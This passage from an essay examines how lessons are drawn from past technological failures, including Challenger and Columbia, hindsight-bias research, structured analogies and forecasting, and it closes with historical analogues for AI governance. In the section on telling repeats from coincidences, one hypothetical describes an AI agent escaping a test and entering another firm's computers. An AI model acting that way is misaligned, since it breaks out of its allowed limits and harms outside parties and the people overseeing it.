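
The shuttle's design requirements ruled out the foam losses that NASA's managers came to accept, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. But from the design stage NASA had also expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for repairs, so it treated foam damage as a maintenance problem from the first flight. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings before 1986, but Vaughan found no similar memos about foam. A lesson about O-rings alone would not have saved Columbia,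 because NASA needed the more general lesson that a shuttle's safe return does not show that a known fault is harmless.

Vaughan and the board agree closely, but she worked on the board's staff and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Her well-developed theory of the first accident may also have made it easier for her to see the same thing in the second. However, the evidence that foam strikes had become routine comes from the record of decisions over many flights and doesn't depend on her theory.

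### Whether NASA forgot

After Challenger, NASA kept better records of faults and let engineers take part in every stage of the pre-launch review. It brought astronauts into management and created a safety office at headquarters. The presidential commission investigating Challenger had recommended giving that office direct authority over safety staff at NASA's other centres, but NASA didn't do so. Those staff still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

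Other improvements disappeared later. NASA received extra funding after the Challenger accident, but budget cuts followed, and the agency reduced its safety staff and passed more of their work to contractors, as it had before 1986. It also had to keep to a schedule for building the International Space Station. Vaughan doubts that fading memories fully explain these changes, because the White House and Congress set NASA's budgets and goals.

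She also warns that the loss of Columbia makes it easy to overlook mistakes that the earlier reforms prevented. The flight record can't show whether the reforms made the shuttle safer. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight and Columbia 88 flights later, on the 113th, but a constant risk of about 1.8% per flight could easily produce the same record. NASA then flew the shuttle 22 more times without another loss, and it had about a two in three chance of doing so at that same level of risk.

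The US Navy appears to have done more than NASA to teach its staff about the Challenger accident. From 1996, the Navy's nuclear reactor programme trained more than 5,000 of its staff on the accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers. It had a database of lessons, but managers did not have to use it.

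The Navy programme also records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who wants to drop one can check whether the reason still applies. Bridge designers had no such record when they decided that Roebling's stays were redundant.

By 2003, the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Challenger course can't explain much of that record, since many of those years came before 1996. The board chose the Navy for comparison because it was already known for safety. The board also noted that the Navy's submarine safety programme was relatively immune to budget pressure, so NASA could copy the training and still face that pressure.

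After the Columbia report, NASA hired a consultancy to change its culture within three years. The consultancy's first survey had a response rate of 40%. Vaughan complains that its plan concentrated on teaching managers to listen and engineers to speak up, and did not address deadlines or the distribution of power. When she explained the findings at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her why they couldn't just replace the individuals involved.

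### Telling a repeat from a coincidence

Two similar failures don't by themselves show that anyone ignored a lesson. The people responsible for the second must have had time to hear about the first and to find out why it happened. The dates are therefore worth checking before calling something a repeat:

| Earlier event | Later event | Gap | What people could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| United crew misreads a landing clearance near Dulles, 1974 | TWA crash, 1974 | Six weeks | United had warned only its own pilots |
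| Milford Haven collapse, 1970 | West Gate collapse, 1970 | A few months | A similar bridge had fallen, but perhaps not why |
| Crowd sways the Auckland Harbour Bridge, 1975 | Millennium Bridge closes, 2000 | 25 years | Crowds can make a bridge sway sideways |
| Challenger, 1986 | Columbia, 2003 | 17 years | The full findings of a presidential commission |

Milford Haven killed four people and West Gate killed 35, so acting quickly after the first collapse could have saved many lives. But the collapses were only a few months apart, which is often too little time for an inquiry to establish a cause, let alone for engineers elsewhere to redo the calculations for a half-built bridge, so it would be unfair to treat West Gate as the same sort of failure as Columbia.

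The Millennium Bridge is a less clear case. Its designers had little time to learn from the Passerelle Solferino, which opened in 1999. They had 25 years to learn from the swaying of a highway bridge in Auckland, but footbridge engineers generally regarded such cases as anomalies, and the knowledge hadn't reached the people who needed it.

When AI developers have similar failures close together, judging whether one of them missed a lesson requires knowing when each failure happened, when the developer noticed it and when others could read about it. Suppose that in January one company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, gets out of a test and into another firm's computers. The company notices in March and publishes an account in May. A rival whose agent does the same in April has not ignored a published lesson, but a rival whose agent does it in August had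 a chance to learn from the account. The first company could have started learning in March, or even in January if it had been checking its logs. Anyone who orders such cases by publication date may mistake old failures that were reported late for new repeats.

If the first company reported its mistake only to the state of California, which will anonymise its public summaries, a rival could repeat the mistake a year later without having seen a usable account of it.

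## How knowing the outcome distorts the lesson

People who work out why something failed already know that it failed, so the lesson they draw can be wrong from the start. In the spring of 1974 the Oregon State Penitentiary gave Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer and model prisoner, an overnight pass meant to keep inmates in touch with the outside world. He fled, kidnapped a couple and probably murdered them. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted.

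If it was obvious that Bowles would escape, the lesson for the warden is to refuse passes to prisoners who are plainly going to escape, which helps nobody. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight* (1974), suggested that Bowles's good behaviour in prison may have made the pass look reasonable at the time. If so, wardens can't predict escapes well, and the state should find a better way of identifying risky prisoners, stop issuing passes, or explain the risk to the public. People choose between these lessons according to how foreseeable they think the escape was, and they tend to overestimate that once they know what happened, which is called hindsight bias.

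### The Gurkha experiment

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of four outcomes as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been in light of the passage. In one run, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were:

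| Outcome | Group told no outcome | Group told this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The effect was unusually large in this run. Across 24 such comparisons, using four different events, the estimate rose every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

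The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In a second run, the fact that the officers had learned caution late scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. So the reported outcome changed which facts the students saw as causes, although they had all read the same passage.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Suppose someone draws two red balls and two blue ones from an urn of unknown contents, putting each ball back. If the fifth ball is blue, she should think blue a little more likely than before. Her mistake would be to believe she had thought so all along. Fischhoff tested for this by telling new students the outcome and asking them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high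 on average. When he asked others to guess how uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, about three-quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

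Later research suggests that the bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained only about 3% of the variation in people's answers. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed.

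Doubling the odds would make a 5% risk look like about 10%. That could change a close judgement about whether a manager should have acted, but it would not make a freak accident look inevitable. The effect may be stronger in a real inquiry, where investigators spend months building a coherent account. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) report that the bias grows when people have a simple causal explanation or a good story.

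### Why an unsurprising past teaches nothing

In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1980), Fischhoff uses these results to argue that, paradoxically, the feeling of understanding the past can stop people learning from it. People understand the world through rules about what leads to what, and they implicitly test those rules each time they look at a past event. An event that was unlikely under the rules is a reason to change them. But if people come to believe that they expected the event, the rules seem to have passed the test.

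Suppose engineers use a model that gives their plant a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, while a rival model gives it 20%. A leak is ten times as likely if the rival model is right, so a leak should make the engineers multiply the odds in its favour by ten. If they misremember their own model's figure as 10% after the leak, they will only double those odds and will probably keep their model.

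People who know the outcome may also fix the wrong thing. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy removed Admiral Kimmel from his command and lowered his rank. The Navy needed better officers if Kimmel could have foreseen the attack. Otherwise, a new admiral would have been surprised too, and the Navy needed to spend more on detecting surprises or preparing for them. The NASA administrators who wanted to replace individuals after the Columbia accident were likewise assuming that NASA needed better people.

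Hindsight is still useful for deciding what to do next. In an example from Roese and Vohs, a doctor misses a tumour that becomes obvious on a later X-ray. The new X-ray should guide the patient's treatment, but it can't show that the doctor was careless.

Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it. *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976) reports three experiments with about 320 people, using general knowledge questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People who saw the answers overestimated how many they would have known. Neither urging them to think harder nor explaining the bias and how to avoid it had any appreciable effect.

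Fischhoff considered arguing against the outcome more effective than a warning, but still inadequate alone. Someone who has just explained why the British were bound to win would question each of her reasons and try to argue that the British could have lost. Roese and Vohs also conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias. Another method, which Fischhoff proposed for the Oregon case, takes more work but doesn't require anyone to forget the outcome. Investigators would disguise the prisoner's file, send it to other wardens and ask whether they would have issued the pass.

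### Studying only the failures

Inquiries begin with something that went wrong, so they rarely include people who made the same choice and got away with it. Suppose investigators study 20 explosions at chemical plants and find that managers had postponed maintenance at 16 of them. Postponement looks like the main cause. But suppose the industry has 1,000 plants, and managers had postponed maintenance at 800 of them:

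| | Exploded | Did not explode | Share that exploded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance postponed | 16 | 784 | 2% |
| Maintenance on time | 4 | 196 | 2% |

In this industry, plants that postponed maintenance were no more likely to explode. If managers had postponed it at only 200 plants, the same 16 explosions would have destroyed 8% of those plants, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The 20 accident reports could be identical in both cases, so investigators can't tell the cases apart without counting the plants that didn't explode. Even then, plants that postpone maintenance might also be older, so a higher explosion rate among them would not prove that postponement caused the explosions.

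Fischhoff says that people concentrate on cases where the suspected cause and the outcome occur together. The explanation that the bridges failed because designers stretched their designs too far is incomplete, because nobody has counted the bridges that were stretched just as far and stood. The same problem applies to the normalisation of deviance at NASA. Many organisations may live with known faults for decades without an accident, and sociologists have little reason to study them.

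A failure also doesn't show what kind of mistake someone made. Ford saved a little money on the fuel tank of each Pinto, and a court ordered it to pay $125 million in a well-known lawsuit. Ford may have done its sums correctly, even though the size of the judgment suggests otherwise. If the cheaper design saved $50 on each of a million cars, to use Fischhoff's illustrative figure, Ford saved $50 million, and an appeal cut the judgment to $6 million. Ford's mistake may have been to treat the tank as a question of cost, which better sums would not have corrected. It is therefore worth finding out what problem people thought they were solving before deciding what they got wrong.

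### Explanations that fit only one case

An explanation can account for every detail of one failure and still be useless for the next, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Fischhoff compares such an explanation to a suit cut so closely to one man in one pose that it no longer fits when he breathes out.

An investigator who knows the outcome can easily find a false explanation when there are few cases and many possible causes. Suppose one of four similar ferries sinks, and she compares them on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the captain was over fifty. Even if the answers are unrelated to the sinking and each is equally likely to be yes or no, any given question has a one in eight chance of setting the lost ferry apart from the other three. She should expect two or three of the questions to seem to explain the sinking perfectly by luck, and these won't help her predict whether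 a fifth ferry will sink.

During the Blitz, the number of hits in each small area of London almost exactly matched what random bombing would produce. Londoners still developed elaborate theories about where German bombers were aiming and used them to decide when to take cover.

Adding detail makes an explanation less probable, as it does a scenario, but it can make the explanation feel stronger. In an experiment that Fischhoff cites, people generally preferred a bet that seven independent events would all happen over a bet that a coin would land heads. Each event had a 90% chance, but the chance of all seven was only about 48%.

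The proper test of an explanation is whether it works on new cases. For a rare disaster, that may mean waiting decades, so investigators should be more willing to trust an explanation that uses few causes and that someone has already checked on other accidents.

### Which events seemed important at the time

Hindsight matters more if people usually can't tell at the time which events will be important, and the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that they can't. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far. Even this chronicler could not say how important today's events are, because their importance depends partly on what happens later.

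In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested this on 1,952,029 cables that US diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy. The researchers measured how important each cable seemed at the time by signs such as its secrecy and whether the sender had marked it for the president's or secretary of state's attention.

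The test on the 1979 cables compared these scores with the historians' choices. At the cut-off that best balanced false alarms and misses, the scores picked out 770 cables, but the historians later chose only 17 of these and 151 others. A machine learning model, trained on the text and labels of the earlier cables, served as a stand-in for the ideal chronicler. It picked out 200 cables, of which the historians chose 27.

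These results are poor, but the diplomats did better than chance. Cables with high scores were about 42 times as likely to end up in the official record as the 1979 cables overall (one in 45, compared with about one in 1,900). The model also did better than these results suggest, since 83 of its 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as its correct picks, and the historians probably didn't need several cables on one negotiation. The scores are only a rough guide to what diplomats thought, because the researchers decided how much weight to give each sign of importance.

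Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was largely right, because insignificant events far outnumber significant ones. The model ranked one cable near the bottom that was part of a review of the State Department's ban on hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and looked like routine administration, but historians now see it as part of an important change in gay rights.

Predicting what historians will care about is harder than predicting whether a seal will leak, so the study doesn't show that engineers can't recognise danger. But it does suggest that when a warning memo turns up in a company's files after a disaster, it is hard to judge without knowing how many other memos looked just as alarming and came to nothing.

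### What archives can recover

Historians have a good claim to have known about this problem long before psychologists measured it. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor showed how the signals of an attack were buried among irrelevant ones, and Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that her book strongly influenced his experiments. Historians can also argue that documents written before anyone knew the outcome are a remedy. Such documents can overturn a hindsight judgement, as they did when Vaughan looked for rule-breakers at NASA and found that managers had followed the rules.

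Archives are good for correcting false memories, because a dated forecast shows what somebody expected, whatever they say later. But Fischhoff warns that records of people's deliberations are rare, and having the original evidence does not remove the bias. All the students in the Gurkha experiment read the same passage, and those who knew an outcome still interpreted it differently. A historian who has spent years in the archives may do better than students reading 150 words, but Fischhoff's experiments didn't test that.

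Historians also know what happened when they choose which documents to read and print. Someone who reads only the 1,723 published cables sees the important messages without the nearly two million others that competed for attention. The biographer Douglas Freeman tried to avoid hindsight by refusing to learn about later events while he worked on each period of Robert E. Lee's life. Fischhoff admired the idea but doubted that Freeman could have been unaware that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

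A computer can select documents without using information about what came later. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017) describes a search of diplomatic cables for sudden bursts of traffic on a subject. The two biggest bursts reflected how officials labelled cables about visas and transport. But the search found episodes that historians had largely overlooked, such as a 1975 United Nations debate about who should command foreign troops in South Korea. A similar search of a company's files could show investigators which warnings had stood out before an accident.

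Records are most useful when people write down what they expect, and why, before they know the outcome. Their predictions must also be clear enough for others to check. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study of the risks of nuclear power, and four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Fischhoff found it disturbing that it wasn't clear what the accident showed about whether the study was right.

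## How a past case is applied to a new one

Even when investigators have found the right cause of an accident and people still remember the lesson, someone making a new decision must judge whether the old case is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Statesmen try to do this all the time, though Hegel thought they couldn't do it usefully. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, cite a finding that a third of the testimony at the US Senate's hearing on the country's first development aid programme rested on analogies.

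### The analogies people choose for themselves

According to Green and Armstrong, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded in *Analogies at War* (1992) that most of the early American decisions about the Vietnam War rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. The book's subtitle names three of them: Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and they were at war with him a year later. In Korea, American troops stopped the communist North from taking over the South. Both cases suggest fighting. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communist forces defeated the French army, which suggests staying out, so an official who had already made up his mind could find a precedent for either policy.

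Green and Armstrong, who both research forecasting methods, suspect that people normally search history for a case that supports the forecast they already favour, and stop when they have one. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May had collected examples of American officials who picked unsuitable analogies, or didn't examine them properly, and misjudged what foreign leaders would do. Because these examples are all poor decisions, they can't show how often analogies lead to good ones.

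In one of Green and Armstrong's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after officials decided that the most comparable site was Milford Haven, the Welsh oil port, and looked no further. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show it was safe. Ten years later, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong say this proved the critics right, but the objection would have been sound even without the spill, because a port with a 3% chance of a major spill each year has a 54% chance of going 20 years without one.

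Irrelevant resemblances to a past case can also sway people. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve an invented international crisis. Irrelevant similarities to various historical episodes in the descriptions affected what the students recommended. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. The samples were small, but the coaches' result suggests that expertise does little to prevent this effect.

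The case that comes to mind is often an unusual one. In the experiments in *The least likely of times* (2005), some people had to recall any instance of an event and others had to recall an atypical one. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group then made extreme forecasts, apparently because they didn't realise that their instance was unusual. They were forecasting their own feelings about future events, which is very different from forecasting technology. Still, people are likely to remember famous disasters, which are rarely typical.

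### Comparing cases by a fixed procedure

Green and Armstrong's remedy, which they call structured analogies, makes people look for several cases and takes the final forecast out of their hands. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the new situation and, if possible, lists the outcomes it could have. The administrator takes advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases.
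2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. Each expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its result to one of the possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule, such as taking the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated most similar.

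One expert in the study had to forecast how a hostile bid for a telecommunications company would end. The expert recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a government-ordered merger of agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so that outcome became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, which they disguised where necessary. Experts read a description of up to two pages and chose among three to six outcomes. Some used their unaided judgement and others used structured analogies. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

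| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players demand 55% of revenues | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee disputes the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considers investing in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
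| Manufacturer offers a supermarket a new sales arrangement | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries dispute water from a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses demand more pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| **Average** | **28** | **32** | **46** |

The unaided experts barely beat chance. Those who used analogies did better on every conflict except the nurses' dispute.

Eight conflicts is a small sample, so Green and Armstrong checked how easily chance could have produced this lead. If the two methods were equally good, each gap in the table would be just as likely to favour one as the other, and the eight gaps could fall in 2⁸, or 256, ways. In 11 of them, structured analogies would lead by at least as much as they did, which gives the reported P value of 0.04 (11/256).

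This is a one-tailed test, so it counts only leads for structured analogies. Counting equally large leads for unaided judgement too would double the p-value to about 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Green and Armstrong had predicted the direction beforehand, so their choice of test is defensible, but the evidence isn't strong. Most of the lead comes from the sports and water disputes. Without them, structured analogies averages 36% and unaided judgement 31%.

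Green and Armstrong didn't randomly assign experts to forecast with analogies or unaided, because they considered it unnecessary. Using analogies took more effort, so the people who agreed to do it may have been more diligent. Green and Armstrong counted experts who tried to use analogies but couldn't think of any in the unaided group. These experts were slightly more accurate than the rest of that group, so moving them didn't exaggerate the advantage of using analogies. But it meant that everyone left in the analogies group knew of a relevant case.

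Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one did best. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for everyone else who used the method. But the 60% is based on only 23 forecasts, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. These experts already had the relevant experience, so their accuracy may be due more to their background than to the method.

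Forecasts were 49% accurate when the expert's closest analogy came from their own life or that of someone close to them, and 37% accurate when it came from other people's accounts. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from history, because most of what anyone knows about past technologies comes from other people's accounts. However, the difference could be chance (P = 0.07), and 37% is still better than guessing. Experts with five or more years of experience in managing conflicts were slightly less accurate than the others.

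Using a rule seems to have been worthwhile. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, which were 42% accurate. In the 22 cases where these forecasts contradicted their analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

Combining all the cases made the forecasts less accurate. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining the 210 analogies that the experts had rated, and accuracy was 39% or 40%, compared with 46% when they used only each expert's closest case. Their results support searching for several cases and then relying on the best match, rather than combining them all.

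### Tests on laptops and a space mission

None of the eight conflicts required forecasting how a new technology would behave. The closest was the manufacturer's investment, where structured analogies led by only two percentage points, with three correct forecasts out of eight compared with five out of 14.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) came closer by testing forecasts of how many people would take up a technology. A government in the EU had offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and had offered the parents of high school pupils internet safety training and two months of broadband. Twenty experts forecast the take-up unaided, and another 20 used a looser version of structured analogies in which the experts make the final forecasts themselves.

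The average error was 95% of the true figure for the unaided experts and 87% for those using analogies. But the analogies group did worse on two of the five questions, including how many students would buy a laptop. Its members recalled fewer than one analogy each on average, so the study hardly tested whether comparing many cases helps.

Five more experts met in a restaurant, shared their analogies and agreed on joint forecasts, with an average error of 43%. All five were highly experienced, and before the discussion their individual forecasts already had smaller average errors than the unaided group's on every question. Ten others revised their forecasts after seeing an anonymous summary of the rest of their group's responses. They beat the unaided experts by 27% without exchanging analogies, so some of the restaurant group's advantage may have come from pooling opinions.

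In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them to forecast how many of its scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Unaided students were right 22.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for students using the looser version of structured analogies and 57.1% for groups sharing analogies.

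That last figure looks like four groups out of seven, although the paper describes eight groups. The same pool of students did all three exercises within about a week, with the group exercise last, and the groups had laptops and internet access. Practice or online searches could explain part of the improvement.

In both studies, sharing analogies in a group appeared to help a great deal, whereas Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. Litsiou and colleagues also cite a later review by Armstrong and Green, in which structured analogies reduced errors by 40% on average. But that review covers only three studies, and its authors invented the method.

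No one in these experiments had to forecast a new technology's accidents or side effects, which is what people usually want the history of technological mistakes to help them do.

### How long the curriculum took

For some questions, a forecaster can count what happened in similar cases without deciding which one is closest. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team of academics on a decision-making curriculum for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long the team would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

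Kahneman then asked a team member with a lot of experience with new curricula to think of similar projects. The man said that about 40% of the teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He added that their own team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

The experienced man had presumably also guessed between 18 and 30 months, although he couldn't name a comparable team that had finished so quickly. He knew the relevant history but didn't use it until somebody asked him about it.

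Suppose he was thinking of ten teams, of which four gave up and six finished after at least seven years. None finished within 30 months, but an eleventh still could. A rule of thumb from the French mathematician Laplace adds one success and one failure to the record. This gives the new team a chance of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%, of finishing within 30 months. The same rule gives it a 58% chance of finishing at all. None of the original guesses had allowed for the possibility that the team would never finish.

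This is only one anecdote, and the figures came from one man's memory. A 1994 experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross is better evidence. They asked 123 people how long they would need for a computer assignment, and people were generally too optimistic. Those who first had to think of similar situations were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

A structured comparison with past cases doesn't always forecast better than an expert, however. In a 1993 test on sales promotions for two products, it predicted sales no better than an experienced buyer did. Buyers see the results of many promotions, so perhaps this one was already making the comparison mentally.

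### Which past cases to count

The curriculum expert had an obvious set of past cases, but a new technology usually belongs to many reference classes. These classes can have different base rates, as they did for the city bridge that might open late. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference-class problem.

Suppose a start-up's first product is a home battery, and an insurer wants to know whether the authorities will withdraw it from sale within five years. The insurer finds these records:

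| Reference class | Products | Withdrawn within five years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home batteries | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| First products of start-ups | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Home batteries that were a start-up's first product | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The last class fits best, but it has only four members, so one more withdrawal would have raised the base rate from 25% to 50%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero.

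The insurer can compromise by adding imaginary cases from a broader class. Ten extra cases at the 10% rate for home batteries include one withdrawal, so the estimate becomes (1 + 1)/(4 + 10), or 14%. Ten extra cases at the 30% rate for start-ups include three withdrawals, so the estimate becomes 29%. The insurer still has to choose between the two classes and decide how many cases to add. The start-up will prefer 14% and a competitor will prefer 29%, and both can defend their choice.

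The choice of reference class matters less when all the plausible classes lead to similar conclusions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) calculates three base rates that the analysts could have used. About 4% of the world's countries (8 of 194) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%, and counting only the Middle East raises it to 17%. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered any such figure.

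They chose these classes after everyone knew the answer. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class of countries that had done so would have been tiny but would presumably have had a much higher base rate. Even so, analysts who started from 17% would have had to explain what evidence made them nearly certain.

### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

Chang and colleagues also tested whether people forecast better after learning to use base rates. US intelligence agencies sponsored four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training included reference classes, which Chang and colleagues call comparison classes.

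Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. In the first year, they averaged 0.38 and the control group averaged 0.42. These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The improvement is modest but large for an hour of training, and because forecasters were randomly assigned, the training probably caused it.

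It is harder to know how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. In a master class published by Edge (2015), a member of the project singled out comparison classes among the simple rules the project taught for making a first estimate. But the training also covered averaging forecasts, using statistical models and avoiding common biases. In the first year, other volunteers improved by 11% after a course on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, so forecasters could do just as well without a lesson on comparison classes.

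In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Their scores were best when they ticked comparison classes, averaging 0.17, compared with 0.37 when they ticked nothing. But they ticked comparison classes in only 580 of 6,714 explanations, and the most careful forecasters may simply have ticked that box more often. Principles about political leaders and institutions, which direct attention to the details of a case, had no clear link with accuracy.

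History seems to help forecasters more when they compare several cases by a fixed procedure than when they rely on the first vivid one they remember. The best evidence for this comes from conflicts and world politics, where precedents are often easy to find. But someone forecasting the effects of a new technology may first have to assemble the cases, including technologies that caused no trouble.

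## What past technologies are said to teach about AI

Researchers have already collected many of the historical cases used to draw lessons for AI. The broadest comparison is Vermeer's (2024) *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. It compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already wanted to govern AI in the same ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Others wanted the openness that had shaped the internet, or a pause like the one geneticists observed in the 1970s.

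| Technology | Resources needed | Physical things to control | Agreement on the risk | What copying it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Very high | Bomb materials, tests and missiles | Strong | An international agency |
| Internet | High, then falling | Network hardware | Few people foresaw serious risks | Public funding, with private bodies setting standards |
| Encryption | Low | Almost none | Agreement in 1979, which later broke down | Export controls on software |
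| Genetic engineering | Low | Cell cultures and patients | Strong in 1975, weaker over editing human embryos | A voluntary pause, then safety rules |

Vermeer treats US controls on encryption as a warning. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside the US military had a use for encryption. When businesses began to need it, the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted exports. Determined users still got it, because software is easy to copy, and there is some evidence that American companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. In 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities linked to this practice in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any AI rule that depends on stopping people from sharing software or model weights, the numbers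 that make up a trained model.

His choice among the four depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear approach may suit it. If it poses little danger, the internet is a better guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he leans towards the methods geneticists used. But people can't choose an analogy until they work out which of these descriptions will fit AI. A government that copies the IAEA is assuming that dangerous models will keep needing specialised chips, and it can't check that assumption by studying the history of uranium.

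The comparison also depends on how Vermeer defines each technology. He records genetic engineering as having no military use, although some people in the 1970s worried about biological weapons. The organisers of the geneticists' main meeting left weapons off the agenda, and Vermeer leaves them out too. Counting them would make genetic engineering look more like AI and the geneticists' success look less complete.

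### What historians say about the nuclear analogy

Ten countries have built or acquired nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in the 1960s, so nuclear governance is an attractive model for AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who has written a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns against expecting too much from this model. Governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the agency, and she thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded them to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved believed they couldn't stop it.

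President Eisenhower, who proposed the agency in 1953, also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from bombs. His programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology probably sped up the spread of weapons, according to Vermeer, although important parts of today's controls grew out of it. A body that shared the benefits of AI in the same way could have the same side effect.

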